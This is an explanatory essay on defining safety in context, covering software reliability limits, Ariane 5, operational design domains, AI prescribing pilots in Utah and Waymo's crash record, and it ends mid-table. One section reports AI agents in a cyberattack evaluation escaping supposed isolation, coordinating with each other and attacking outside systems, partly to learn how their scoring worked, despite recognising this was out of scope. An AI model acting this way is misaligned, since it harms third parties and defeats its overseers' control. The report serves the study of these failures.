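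A developer's good record doesn't help much either. Suppose a method has produced ten programs that all met the target. If an observer starts with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next program will succeed. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target, which is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

### What industries do instead

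Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options. Industries could lower their requirements for software or give up on demonstrating its reliability by experiment.

Aviation's software standard, DO-178, sets no numerical limit for software errors because its committee found no way to estimate them with enough confidence. The FAA instead accepts disciplined development methods, which are stricter for software whose failure would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini object that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that can't demonstrate it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out a similar gap in general industry, where IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but states that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

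The British nuclear industry required less of its software. By 1993 its guidelines did not allow a plant's safety analysis to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for each time safety-critical software was needed. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. This approach suits a shutdown system better than flight controls, which work continuously.

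Some engineers think the case against measuring software reliability is overstated. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where it can be measured, a company that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also say they never meant to set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing than in 1993. But after billions of simulated hours, the main doubts are whether the simulator resembles the real world and can recognise a wrong answer. Some requirements have also become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system was allowed at most one failure in 10 million demands, while the one for a newer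 reactor proposed for Britain was allowed at most one in a billion.

They still think some systems have requirements that nobody can verify before the systems enter service. For these, they suggest society could openly accept a looser limit, at least in the early years of use. How much risk to take would then be a political decision, and engineers would not have to claim more than their evidence could support.

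## What does it mean to be safe in an intended context?

An estimate of two deaths per million infusions applies only to infusions like those it was based on. A safety claim therefore needs a description of its context, which should cover at least the six things below.

| Part of the context | An infusion pump on a ward | A change that could undo the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Delivering common drugs at a steady rate | The hospital starts using a drug that kills at much lower doses |
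| Environment | A room with mains power | An ambulance |
| Users | Nurses trained on this model | A temporary nurse who knows a different model |
| Duration | Infusions of up to a day, with yearly servicing | The hospital postpones the servicing |
| Foreseeable misuse | A hurried nurse sometimes overrides a dose limit | Overriding becomes routine |
| Measures assumed to be in place | The pharmacy checks each bag, and someone answers alarms | The night shift loses half its staff |

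Foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier didn't intend but could have predicted from how people behave. ISO/IEC's guide for standards committees includes it in the risks designers have to consider, so a pump manufacturer can't dismiss an overdose just because the manual told nurses to leave the dose limits on. The assumed measures are probably the easiest part to forget, because people outside the manufacturer, such as the nurse who answers the pump's alarm, often carry them out.

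### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry's report, explains how this happened.

The software ran on two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight anyway, so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature. The engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

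During those 40 seconds, the function calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The designers knew of seven variables that could cause such conversions to fail, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that these values would stay well within bounds. They were right about horizontal speed on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. To use invented figures, a number that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 might have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5.

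The conversion failed in the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, in the active one. Each unit detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The main computer processed the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engines to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

Several checks could have caught this. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight control system, engineers replaced the real units with a software model, partly because they considered the units already qualified. Lions's board also noted that the specification stated no limits on the unit's use, and thought that stating them should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. If the specification had included the highest horizontal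 speed the software could handle, Ariane 5's engineers could have compared it with their trajectory.

The board blamed "specification and design errors" in the software, and ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* repeats that conclusion. The French computer scientist Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, argues instead that the accident had a single cause, which lay in system engineering. Le Lann's view fits the reuse of the software better, since a reviewer with only the code and Ariane 4's trajectory would have found the numbers stayed in range. But the board has a point about the shutdown, because switching off both healthy units over one bad number in a function that no longer mattered would have been a poor design on any rocket.

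### The operational design domain

Developers of automated vehicles write down part of the context as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition that includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road and traffic. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, at up to 40 miles per hour, when there is no snow. The car might also drive well in snow, but the company doesn't claim that it does.

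Staying inside the ODD doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the robotaxi is driving towards a low sun, the glare hides a pedestrian from its camera, and the car doesn't brake. No part has failed, and the street, speed and weather are all within the ODD. ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard that covers technical limits and incomplete specifications, calls the glare a triggering condition, a condition in a driving scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour by the system. Engineers who find one can improve the system, perhaps by adding radar, or narrow the ODD to exclude the condition. They can't list every driving situation, so the standard also has them look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, for example by driving many miles on real roads.

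Either the driver or the system must also detect when the car leaves its ODD. Under the levels of automation published by the engineering society SAE International, the driver does this in a car that only assists with steering and speed. At level 3, the system must detect the exit and alert the driver to take over. At level 4 there may be no driver, so the system must detect the exit and bring the car to a reasonably safe stop by itself. A condition such as heavy snow can make this difficult if it both takes the car out of its ODD and impairs its sensors.

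Detecting a problem also doesn't help if the system responds to it wrongly. The units on Ariane 5 detected that a number was out of range and then shut down, which was about the worst possible response.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) extends the ODD to AI agents in banking and insurance, where the domain includes the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. An agent should recognise when a request or situation falls outside its assessed domain, then halt, refuse or escalate as its profile specifies. Halting suits an agent that drafts replies to customers, but it is riskier for one that has made only one of two trades meant to offset each other.

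### Khlaaf's operating envelope for AI

Developers sell general-purpose AI models for many tasks, without one stated use, so there is no obvious equivalent of the robotaxi's city and speed limit. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes their risks impossible to assess. (The models Khlaaf had in mind were GPT-3 and its contemporaries, but today's models have even more uses.)

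The argument is that a hazard, its severity and its probability all depend on what people are doing with the system. If a model misplaces a decimal point, a pupil using it for homework loses a mark, but a patient whose drug dose it calculated may die. Most audits examine a model's general properties and leave out its operating envelope, the conditions under which it is supposed to behave properly. Khlaaf calls evaluating risk without an operating envelope "intractable", because there are too many applications, each with its own risks.

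Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and compares this with aviation. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody has a procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. Developers likewise shouldn't assume they must evaluate a model for every conceivable task before they can assess it for one.

To describe the envelope, Khlaaf proposes a taxonomy with five categories. The last column is a rough count of the main entries in each.

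| Category | Sample entries | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Health, law, finance | 17 |
| Users and agents | End user, person whose data trained the model, human reviewer | 8 |
| Vector, the part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, model, interface | 6 |
| Protected characteristics | Race, age, disability | 19 |
| Assets | Computing power, data, money | 7 |

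An assessor picks an application and considers what could go wrong in each combination of the other four. For example, from health, end user, training data, race and data, the assessor identifies the hazard that a skin cancer classifier trained on too few pictures of darker skin may mistake a patient's cancer for a harmless mark.

The method is thorough, but it involves a lot of work. One application gives

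8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations.

Many of these will be irrelevant or overlap, and an assessor will have to decide which to skip. Two analysts could therefore produce very different lists of hazards from the same taxonomy. The taxonomy also has no category for how long the system will run, though Khlaaf encourages users to add their own categories.

Khlaaf's version also serves a different purpose from a car's ODD. Protected characteristics and assets mostly describe who or what could suffer a loss, so the taxonomy helps people find hazards but doesn't define a boundary that an AI system could detect crossing. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of each hazard out of scope as an open problem, so an assessor who follows the method will know much more about what could go wrong, but not whether the risk is below any safety threshold.

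The comparison with aviation is less one-sided than Khlaaf suggests, because regulators also certify aircraft engines separately, with stated operating limits that the aircraft's manufacturer has to keep the engine within. AI developers could similarly test a model by itself and declare its limits, which is close to what Lions's board wanted for rocket parts. However, an engine's limits are set in quantities that instruments can measure, such as temperature and speed, and nobody has a comparable way to measure how unfamiliar a legal question is to a model.

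### Usage policies, access limits and deployments

A developer could reply to Khlaaf that general-purpose models do have a context in practice. Developers set usage policies for what customers may do with a model and limit who can use it, and the companies that build products on it can assess each product.

Usage policies are the weakest of these. If a policy forbids using a chatbot for medical diagnosis but the developer knows that many people do it anyway, diagnosis is a foreseeable misuse and belongs in the assessment. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10,000 ignores a rule, 10,000 people are using it outside the stated context. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise argues that assessors of the most advanced models have to look beyond intended uses. A policy still helps assign blame, and it can narrow the context as far as the developer enforces it.

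Access limits work better because they change who the users are. A model that only vetted hospitals can reach has far fewer likely users and misuses than a public chatbot. But the limits hold only while the developer controls the model, and a developer who publishes the weights gives up that control.

The most convincing part of the reply is that developers can assess each deployment. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) starts from the same idea, because neither general lists of AI risks nor benchmarks can identify the risks that matter for a given use. Assessing each use takes a lot of work, but the amount is finite. *Agent Reliability Profiles* gives a preliminary list of 52 candidate uses in finance. However, assessing each deployment is more or less what Khlaaf asked for, so a developer who relies on this reply has accepted most of the argument.

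It also leaves two gaps. First, if a bank buys an agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model, each of the three may assume that one of the others assessed the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little guidance on where to draw the boundaries of such composite systems. Second, if 1,000 companies use the same model and each accepts a small risk from the same flaw, no single assessment will include the combined risk, just as no single line in a list of 200 hazards includes the risk of the whole system.

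### Acne treatment in Utah

One of the narrowest contexts so far for a medical AI is a pilot programme for treating acne. In October 2026, Utah approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions under physicians' oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Utah residents aged 18 and over verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone (ABC News, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). The app can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, and only for mild to moderate acne. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

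The context is also legally binding. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla relaxes the state's rules for twelve months, and only for the services in Nolla's proposal. All parties must sign any change to the proposal. Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output, so it has a financial reason to keep the app within its limits.

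Physicians' oversight is one of the measures assumed to be in place, and the pilot loosens it in stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

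To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The targets are sensible, but meeting them is limited evidence of safety. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000, by the same formula that gives the length of failure-free tests. A good result in the first stage also reflects the work of the two physicians who checked every prescription, and they are absent from the second stage. The agreement rate is better evidence about the AI alone, but an average can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and the AI is wrong about five of them and nobody else. It would reach 95 percent agreement despite being wrong about half of the patients with dark skin.

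In the third stage, a physician could easily miss an occasional mistake that causes no obvious side effect. If 10 of the 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, the chance that at least one of them is in the 10 percent sample is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

Most of the app's safety probably comes from the choice of task. The wrong cream for mild acne seldom does much harm, so the state can tolerate some uncertainty about how often patients get one. The weak point is detecting cases outside the app's domain. The app gives each patient an acne severity score, and if it relies on that score to decide whom to refer, a patient whose severe acne it misjudges as mild will stay in the programme. The same error both takes the app outside its domain and prevents it from detecting this. Patients can message a physician at any time, which helps those who realise something is wrong.

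Utah's other AI prescribing pilot has caused more conflict. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In Doctronic's context, unlike Nolla's, patients have the protection that a clinician has already chosen the drug. But a mistake with a diabetes drug can do far more harm than one with an acne cream, so a narrow task isn't necessarily low-risk.

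### An evaluation that wasn't isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the test in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. Both decisions were reasonable if the isolation held. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the isolation failed, and the models broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

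METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a second failed assumption. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another as well, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

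Isolation was part of the environment and also the main safeguard, so when it failed, the models were in a different context with fewer safeguards than usual. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, which may well be true, but they weren't in use during the test. OpenAI's report also describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and compromising an internal system in early July. Either event was a reason to check whether the isolation still worked before starting a large test with safeguards off.

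The agents themselves were little help as a final safeguard. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. This contradicts the assumption behind an ODD for agents that an agent will stop when it notices it has left its domain.

The usual ways of defining a context for a general-purpose model would not have covered this case, because there was no customer to follow a usage policy and no product to assess. A developer could reasonably argue that an internal test is also a use and can have its own risk assessment, but that assessment would have to include people outside the company. Like the chemical plant's neighbour, Hugging Face was exposed to the risk and had no part in the decision to run the test.

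## Do the definitions work for driverless cars?

Engineers and regulators have tried these definitions more fully on driverless cars than on any other AI system. A robotaxi company can state which streets and weather its cars are built for, most of the possible losses are familiar, and human drivers provide a baseline. Robotaxis have also driven far enough on public roads that the companies' earlier claims can be checked against crash records.

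### Unreasonable risk and positive risk balance

Companies argue for the safety of driverless cars under two rival standards. The first is absence of unreasonable risk, the wording of ISO 26262. Waymo (2025), a robotaxi company, calls it the current definition of safety in industry and regulation. The second, positive risk balance, requires a car to cause less harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 along with other restrictions, such as a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash. Koopman and Widen point out that the industry usually cites only the risk balance part of that proposal.

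A positive risk balance gives a company a definite figure to beat, but it needs rules for counting. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses an illustrative baseline for a car that drives itself in traffic jams: 10 fatal injuries, 140 severe ones and 750 slight ones per billion hours of driving in those conditions. If the automated car halved the fatal and severe injuries but raised the slight ones to 900, someone would have to decide how to weigh slight injuries against deaths and severe injuries before anyone could say whether the balance was positive. The framework also excludes collisions that other road users cause and the car can't prevent, whereas Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the choice of rule could determine whether a car passes.

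Waymo uses both standards. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases a new version of its driving system. For five of them, Waymo's engineers do roughly the following:

- They simulate conflicts that other road users start, and compare the car with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.
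- They predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare them with an adjusted human rate.
- They estimate how often the car will stop improperly, get stranded or hold up other vehicles.
- They check whether it obeys traffic rules.
- They study scenarios that could cause severe injuries, including how often new ones still turn up.

The comparison with human drivers is therefore one part of Waymo's case for absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues reject the choice between averages and single events, and want evidence of both. They don't think anyone can yet combine all the risks into one number, so the people who approve a release have to weigh the results together. They also publish no targets, so an outsider can learn that Waymo counts stranded cars but not how many it would consider too many. They want industry and regulators to agree first on what to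 measure.

### 275 million miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/T bound for tests without failures, the distance is

3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

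A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. But at the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths, and doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. Its cars covered most of the distance after the company started selling rides, so it based the decision to start on other evidence.

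The 3/T bound also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of the miles in its safety record. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology to get enough data.

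Injuries are easier to judge than deaths because they are more common. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would support the same kind of claim.

### Waymo's record on city streets

The counts below come from Waymo's comparison with human drivers over the same distance. (Those in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that it publishes.)

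| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate a precise rate, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between three and the expected number. Even if Waymo was lucky and its cars would normally have had nine, nine would still be about 85 percent below the expected number.

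The percentage reductions depend on the human baseline. Waymo's cars had fairly similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But the reduction was 90 percent in San Francisco and only 65 percent in Los Angeles, because the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is fairer than using a city average, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day.

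It also assumes that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

Critics could also object that the baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that addresses the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent lower than for recent human-driven models.

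Independent researchers have reached a similar result on injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis finds the largest reduction in injury crashes among the three biggest cities in its data. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crashes, but they show that the size of the reduction varies with the city and the kind of crash counted.

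There is now strong evidence that Waymo has a positive risk balance for injuries on the city streets where it operates. The evidence doesn't cover snow, which is rare in those cities, or freeways, which Waymo excludes because its cars have driven too few miles on them. No one can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS notes, companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

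### What the averages missed

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Pulling over after a crash is usually cautious. Koopman and Widen report that Cruise tried to portray the case as an unforeseeable freak event, but they consider it highly problematic for a car to move before it has located someone it has just hit.

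In a crash rate, this counts as one serious injury. If a Waymo car did the same thing, the company's count of serious crashes would rise from three to four, and its reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 95 percent to 93 percent. A regulator could not learn from that change that the software could drive off with a person under the car.

Crash rates can also leave out events that matter for safety. By August 2023 the San Francisco fire department had made 74 reports of robotaxis interfering with its work, up from 55 earlier that month. Some cars stopped in the road because they couldn't handle a situation safely, which protected the people nearby but could delay a fire engine on its way to someone else. Nobody showed definitively that any of the 74 incidents harmed a person. Eleven of them happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that needs emergency services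 unusually often. A stationary robotaxi that looks safe when the system boundary is drawn around the car is part of a hazard when the boundary includes the fire department.

Waymo's freeway service had a similar problem. It opened to passengers in California in November 2025. The following May, Waymo paused the service nationwide after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled almost its whole fleet, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). It began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from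 the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Two recalls followed, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, where Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo temporarily kept its cars off freeways in response. The other recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. One of the two problems still had no final fix at the end of November.

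Waymo says that none of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury. The department's concern is still valid, because a hazard needs only to be capable of leading to a loss, and a car among road workers plainly is. The ban is also consistent with Waymo's 82 percent figure, which covers only surface streets. The department banned the cars from the part of their operational design domain where they had repeatedly gone wrong and left the rest alone, which seems reasonable for a fleet with a good record elsewhere.

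A defender of Waymo could add that people also drive into closures, and that 11 incidents mean little without the rate for human drivers to compare them with. Koopman and Widen agree that people make all of these mistakes. But cars with the same software share their mistakes, so thousands may misread the same closure.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen respond to such cases by changing the definitions. They define a safety constraint as a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or another aspect of the system. A system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all of its constraints. One constraint will usually be that the total risk is low enough, and absence of unreasonable risk and a positive risk balance can both be constraints. They broaden loss to include harm to society at large, and risk to include patterns of losses, so that many small incidents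 in one neighbourhood can matter more than the sum of their individual losses.

The change is easiest to see in the form of the test. Under a limit on total risk, engineers multiply the probability of each loss by its severity and check that

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ ≤ the limit.

A large enough improvement in one term can make up for another getting worse. Koopman and Widen's definition instead requires the system to pass several separate tests, and doing very well on one doesn't make up for failing another.

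Some of the constraints would be simple rules of behaviour. A car might have to leave the travel lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if its software detects no risk of a collision. It might have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Koopman and Widen think such rules are more practical than a full analysis of the hazards in a city's traffic, which is beyond the resources of a company's safety engineers.

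They also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a driverless car has to enforce its own operating limits. Under this definition, a company can't defend a safety failure by saying its cars weren't designed for the road layout where it happened.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that part of this is unnecessary, because existing definitions of risk already allow for more than physical harm, as long as "harm" covers violations of whatever stakeholders value, such as mobility or obedience to the law. That is a fair criticism of the new definition of loss, but it affects the constraints less, because adding more kinds of harm to a sum still lets a gain in one place offset a loss in another.

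### Fifty lives saved and twenty more pedestrians killed

Koopman and Widen give the example of a driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The invented figures below show how this could look in one region.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Driving system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 | −70 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | −50 |

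The system easily achieves a positive risk balance, but it would fail a constraint that pedestrian deaths must not rise. Pedestrians' share of deaths would increase from one-fifth to four-fifths.

Someone who wanted to reject this system without using constraints could give pedestrian deaths extra weight in the sum. If each one counts w times as much as another death, the two totals are equal when

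80 + 20w = 10 + 40w, so w = 3.5.

The weighted sum would therefore count against the system only if a pedestrian's death were more than 3.5 times as bad as a passenger's. Few people believe that. Many would still object to the system, which suggests that what bothers them is the transfer of risk and not the value of the lives. Hansson's test for fair risk-taking gives one reason: the pedestrians would face more danger so that people in cars could face less. (The objection is weaker if most of the pedestrians also ride in cars.)

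Waymo's data show no sign of such a transfer, since injuries in pedestrian crashes fell by even more than injuries overall. Its record so far would meet this constraint for injuries. Deaths are harder to check, because each extra constraint needs its own evidence. If a fifth of road deaths are pedestrians, showing that a system kills no more of them than human drivers do takes about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death, five times Kalra and Paddock's distance. A long list of constraints on rare losses could be impossible to verify before deployment.

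### The cost of waiting

The main reply to Koopman and Widen is that constraints can lead to more deaths by keeping a safer system off the road. In the example, each year of delay saves 20 pedestrians, but 70 other people die who would have lived. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

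An earlier version of Koopman and Widen's definitions, in *Proposed new definitions for safety (Draft)* (2024), explicitly allows limits on patterns of risk "even if risk pattern constraints worsen net risk". They dropped that phrase from the definition in the published paper but still say that some constraints might reduce net safety.

The effect of a delay depends on what would happen without it. Suppose engineers could fix the pedestrian problem in a year, after which the system would cause 30 deaths a year. If the company would make the fix in that year even after releasing the system now, waiting leads to 50 more deaths and prevents none. If the company would never make the fix unless forced to, waiting leads to 50 more deaths in the first year but 20 fewer in each later year, so it saves lives overall after three and a half years. People who trust companies to keep improving their cars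 after release will therefore see less need for constraints than people who don't. Waymo's freeway service gives some reason for distrust, since its cars kept entering construction zones after the first recall.

A regulator can also impose a constraint without delaying all driverless service. California's ban stopped driverless freeway trips, but Waymo still provided more than half a million rides a week on other streets, where the evidence for its benefits is strongest.

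Public reaction complicates the calculation too. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that statistics about net safety are too abstract to outweigh individual stories about robotaxis blocking fire engines or passing stopped school buses. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the dragging, for example, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. If one shocking failure can end a programme, a company that considers only its average safety may save fewer lives in the long run. But this is an argument about how people react, and they could overreact to a system that was saving lives.

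### What the law requires

Only some of the legal tests compare a driverless car with human drivers. Nolte and colleagues reviewed the UN, European and British rules as they stood in February 2025, and Koopman and Widen describe the American approach.

| Law | Main test | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The vehicle meets specific federal standards and has no defect that poses an unreasonable risk | None |
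| UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The vehicle is free of unreasonable risk | A competent and careful driver |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle travels to an "acceptably safe standard" and is acceptably unlikely to break traffic laws | Careful and competent drivers |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a dangerous defect, which may be a pattern of incidents rather than a broken part. One recall concerned a driving system whose programmers had let it roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. NHTSA hasn't historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall, so a company can have to recall every car even if its cars have an excellent average safety record. States add their own rules, as California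 did with its freeway ban.

The UN and EU regulations combine the two rival standards. They require the absence of unreasonable risk, and define unreasonable risk as a higher overall level of risk than with a competent and careful human driver. That makes the test a stricter kind of positive risk balance. Because the test is based on overall risk, a system that shifted deaths from passengers to pedestrians might pass, although the regulations also require vehicles to obey traffic rules. Under American law, a clear pattern of pedestrian deaths could be grounds for a recall regardless of the total number of deaths.

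German law defines safety for driverless vehicles inconsistently. One provision requires that they not endanger life or limb, another allows risk up to the general level in local traffic, and a third requires evidence that they are safer than human-driven vehicles. Nolte and colleagues point out that the strictest wording, taken literally, would prohibit driverless vehicles.

Nolte and colleagues find Britain's Act the most consistent of the laws they reviewed. It openly allows some risk, and it treats breaking traffic laws and inconveniencing the public as problems in their own right, so it could cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without hurting anyone. The Act requires the government to set out the details in safety principles, but Nolte and colleagues found no detailed rules yet.

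The hardest part of applying the British and UN tests may be measuring their baseline, a careful and competent driver. Such a driver is better than the average one, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's 82 percent reduction would shrink to 64 percent. Nobody knows whether half is right. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers, because there are no good data on how many miles people drive in that state. A regulator would have to rely partly on simulations, such as Waymo's comparisons of its cars with a model of an attentive driver.

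## Which harms from AI count as safety losses?

Most of the losses a driverless car could cause are ones that engineers have counted for decades, such as deaths, injuries and wrecked vehicles. A chatbot can cause some of these too, for example by telling a patient to take ten times the right dose. But it could also deepen a user's depression, rank job applicants by race or help someone plan a poisoning. Whether the chatbot is safe depends on which of these outcomes count as losses, and people who work on AI safety have drawn up very different lists of losses.

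### The engineering core

Safety engineers have traditionally counted death, injury and property damage as safety losses, and more recently environmental damage. They also count severe psychological damage such as trauma, but have mostly treated mental strain as a side issue. For example, they worry about an overloaded pilot mainly because the pilot may crash. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, suggest three reasons why physical harm came first. Nearly everyone agrees that it is bad, so regulators can act on it without taking a political side. It is also fairly easy to observe and count, and older machines couldn't do much harm of other kinds.

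Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, starts from this tradition in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024). The paper defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and explains each term. The examples in the last column are about a hypothetical chatbot that gives medical advice.

| Term | What Habli means by it | Example |
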